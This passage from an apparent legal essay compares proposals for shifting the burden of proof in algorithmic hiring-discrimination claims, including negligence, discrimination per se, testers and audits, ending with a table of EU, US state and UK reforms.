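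The evidence would come from "algorithmic transparency reports" on a model's purpose, data, performance and uses. Páez would add a history of earlier versions and the problems found in them. He compares this to early drug trials, where others will underestimate the risk of similar drugs if companies do not publish their failures. Without such reports, the applicant would have trouble showing that the employer had done nothing.

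Páez does not make clear how much care is enough. At one point he asks the claimant to prove that the employer took no precautions, and at another he requires the employer to show that it took every possible measure. Suppose the employer in the invented case tested the tool once at its default settings, found a gap of 2.5 points and then changed the settings without testing again. It would win under the first standard but lose under the second.

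A more basic objection is that negligence could protect employers better than current law does. Disparate impact does not require fault, so a careful employer still has to justify a ten-point gap. Under Páez's approach, it might only have to show that it had been careful. He would reply that claimants have little chance of proving a less discriminatory alternative under current law. But they have to prove one only if the employer has justified its tool. He also limits his argument to employers that build their own models, which excludes the employer in the invented case.

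Ifeoma Ajunwa's theory of "discrimination per se", which Páez discusses, is stricter. An employer's failure to audit its hiring system and correct any disparate impact would be prima facie evidence of intentional discrimination. The employer would then have to prove that its practice was not discriminatory. An employer that never audited its system could therefore face damages that Title VII allows for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. But a failure to audit may show only carelessness, not intent. Páez also thinks the theory goes against a general move in American law from strict liability towards reasonable care.

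Both theories would need new legislation or a considerable change in the courts' approach. Both also need a clear standard for what counts as an adequate audit. Páez prefers voluntary industry standards set by an independent body, while Ajunwa wants the law to require audits.

### Testers, reporting and audits

Kim and Eisler would leave the burden of proof alone and help claimants to meet it, through testers, outcome reports and regulators' audits.

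American courts have made testing online systems safer for researchers, but testers' right to sue is less certain. Kim and Eisler cite a 2020 ruling that using fictitious profiles in breach of a website's terms does not violate the main federal computer crime law. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), however, the Supreme Court has required people who sue over breaches of a statute to show a more concrete injury, which may be hard for a tester who never wanted the job. The federal appeals court in Chicago allowed employment testers to sue in 2000, before *TransUnion*. Even if testers could not sue, their results could still help a real applicant.

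In the invented case, testers who sent matched applications might find that the tool treated a woman's name differently. But if most of the ten-point gap came from the weight given to recent experience, they would miss that part unless they also varied the work histories.

A report for the applicant's own vacancy would give her the 30% and 20% pass rates, so the employer would have to justify its tool under Title VII. But an annual report might come out too late, because she normally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC.

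Existing laws require less than Kim and Eisler propose. California's privacy rules require companies to assess the risks of some automated decisions, but to send the regulator only summaries and executives' declarations. The EU requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but not to report the system's results regularly. US federal policy is moving away from Kim and Eisler's proposal, since the EEOC plans to end the workforce reports that they use as their model.

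They also identify a constitutional difficulty. Once a report reveals a disparity, correcting it may mean redesigning the tool with sex or race in mind, and the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to official decisions based on race. They reply that a neutral test run by a computer is less open to accusations of political motives than a human investigator's judgment. This reply addresses objections to finding disparities better than it addresses objections to correcting them.

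### The reforms compared

| Reform | What the claimant shows first | What the other side must answer | Effect on the rejected applicant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | A plausible claim, then a defect, damage and causation, with presumptions | Developer: disclose evidence and rebut any presumption | None, unless she suffers a recognised injury | Covers products marketed after December 8, 2026 |
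| AI Liability Directive | A plausible claim, then fault that probably affected the output | Developer or deployer: disclose evidence, then disprove fault or causation where presumed | Could have got evidence before suing | Withdrawn October 2025 |
| Bertolini's strict liability | Harm caused by a high-risk system | One operator: care is no defence | No need to prove fault, if the law covers discrimination | Recommendation |
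| TUC bill | That high-risk AI made the decision | Employer: no discrimination, or an audit and safeguards | Wins if the employer has no evidence | Not enacted |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nothing, to get a notice and explanation | Deployer: explain and offer human review | Learns that a tool rejected her | Due January 1, 2027 |
| California's employment rules | A disparity | Employer: justify the practice, with its testing taken into account | Better records, but needs the pass rates | In force since October 2025 |
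| New Jersey's rules | A disparity | Employer: prove the practice is necessary | Keeps the burden on the employer if federal law weakens | Adopted December 2025 |
| *Impact Ipsa Loquitur* | A disparity or predatory terms | Lender: show neutrality and fairness | Little, because it concerns loans | Academic proposal |
| Páez's negligence | No precautions against bias | Employer: show the care it took | Wins if nobody tested the tool, but a careful employer may escape | Academic proposal |
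| Ajunwa's discrimination per se | A failure to audit and correct | Employer: prove the practice is not discriminatory | Could claim damages for intentional discrimination | Academic proposal |
| Kim and Eisler's testers, reports and audits | A disparity, with better access to the figures | Employer: justify it under existing law | Could get the pass rates | Academic proposal |
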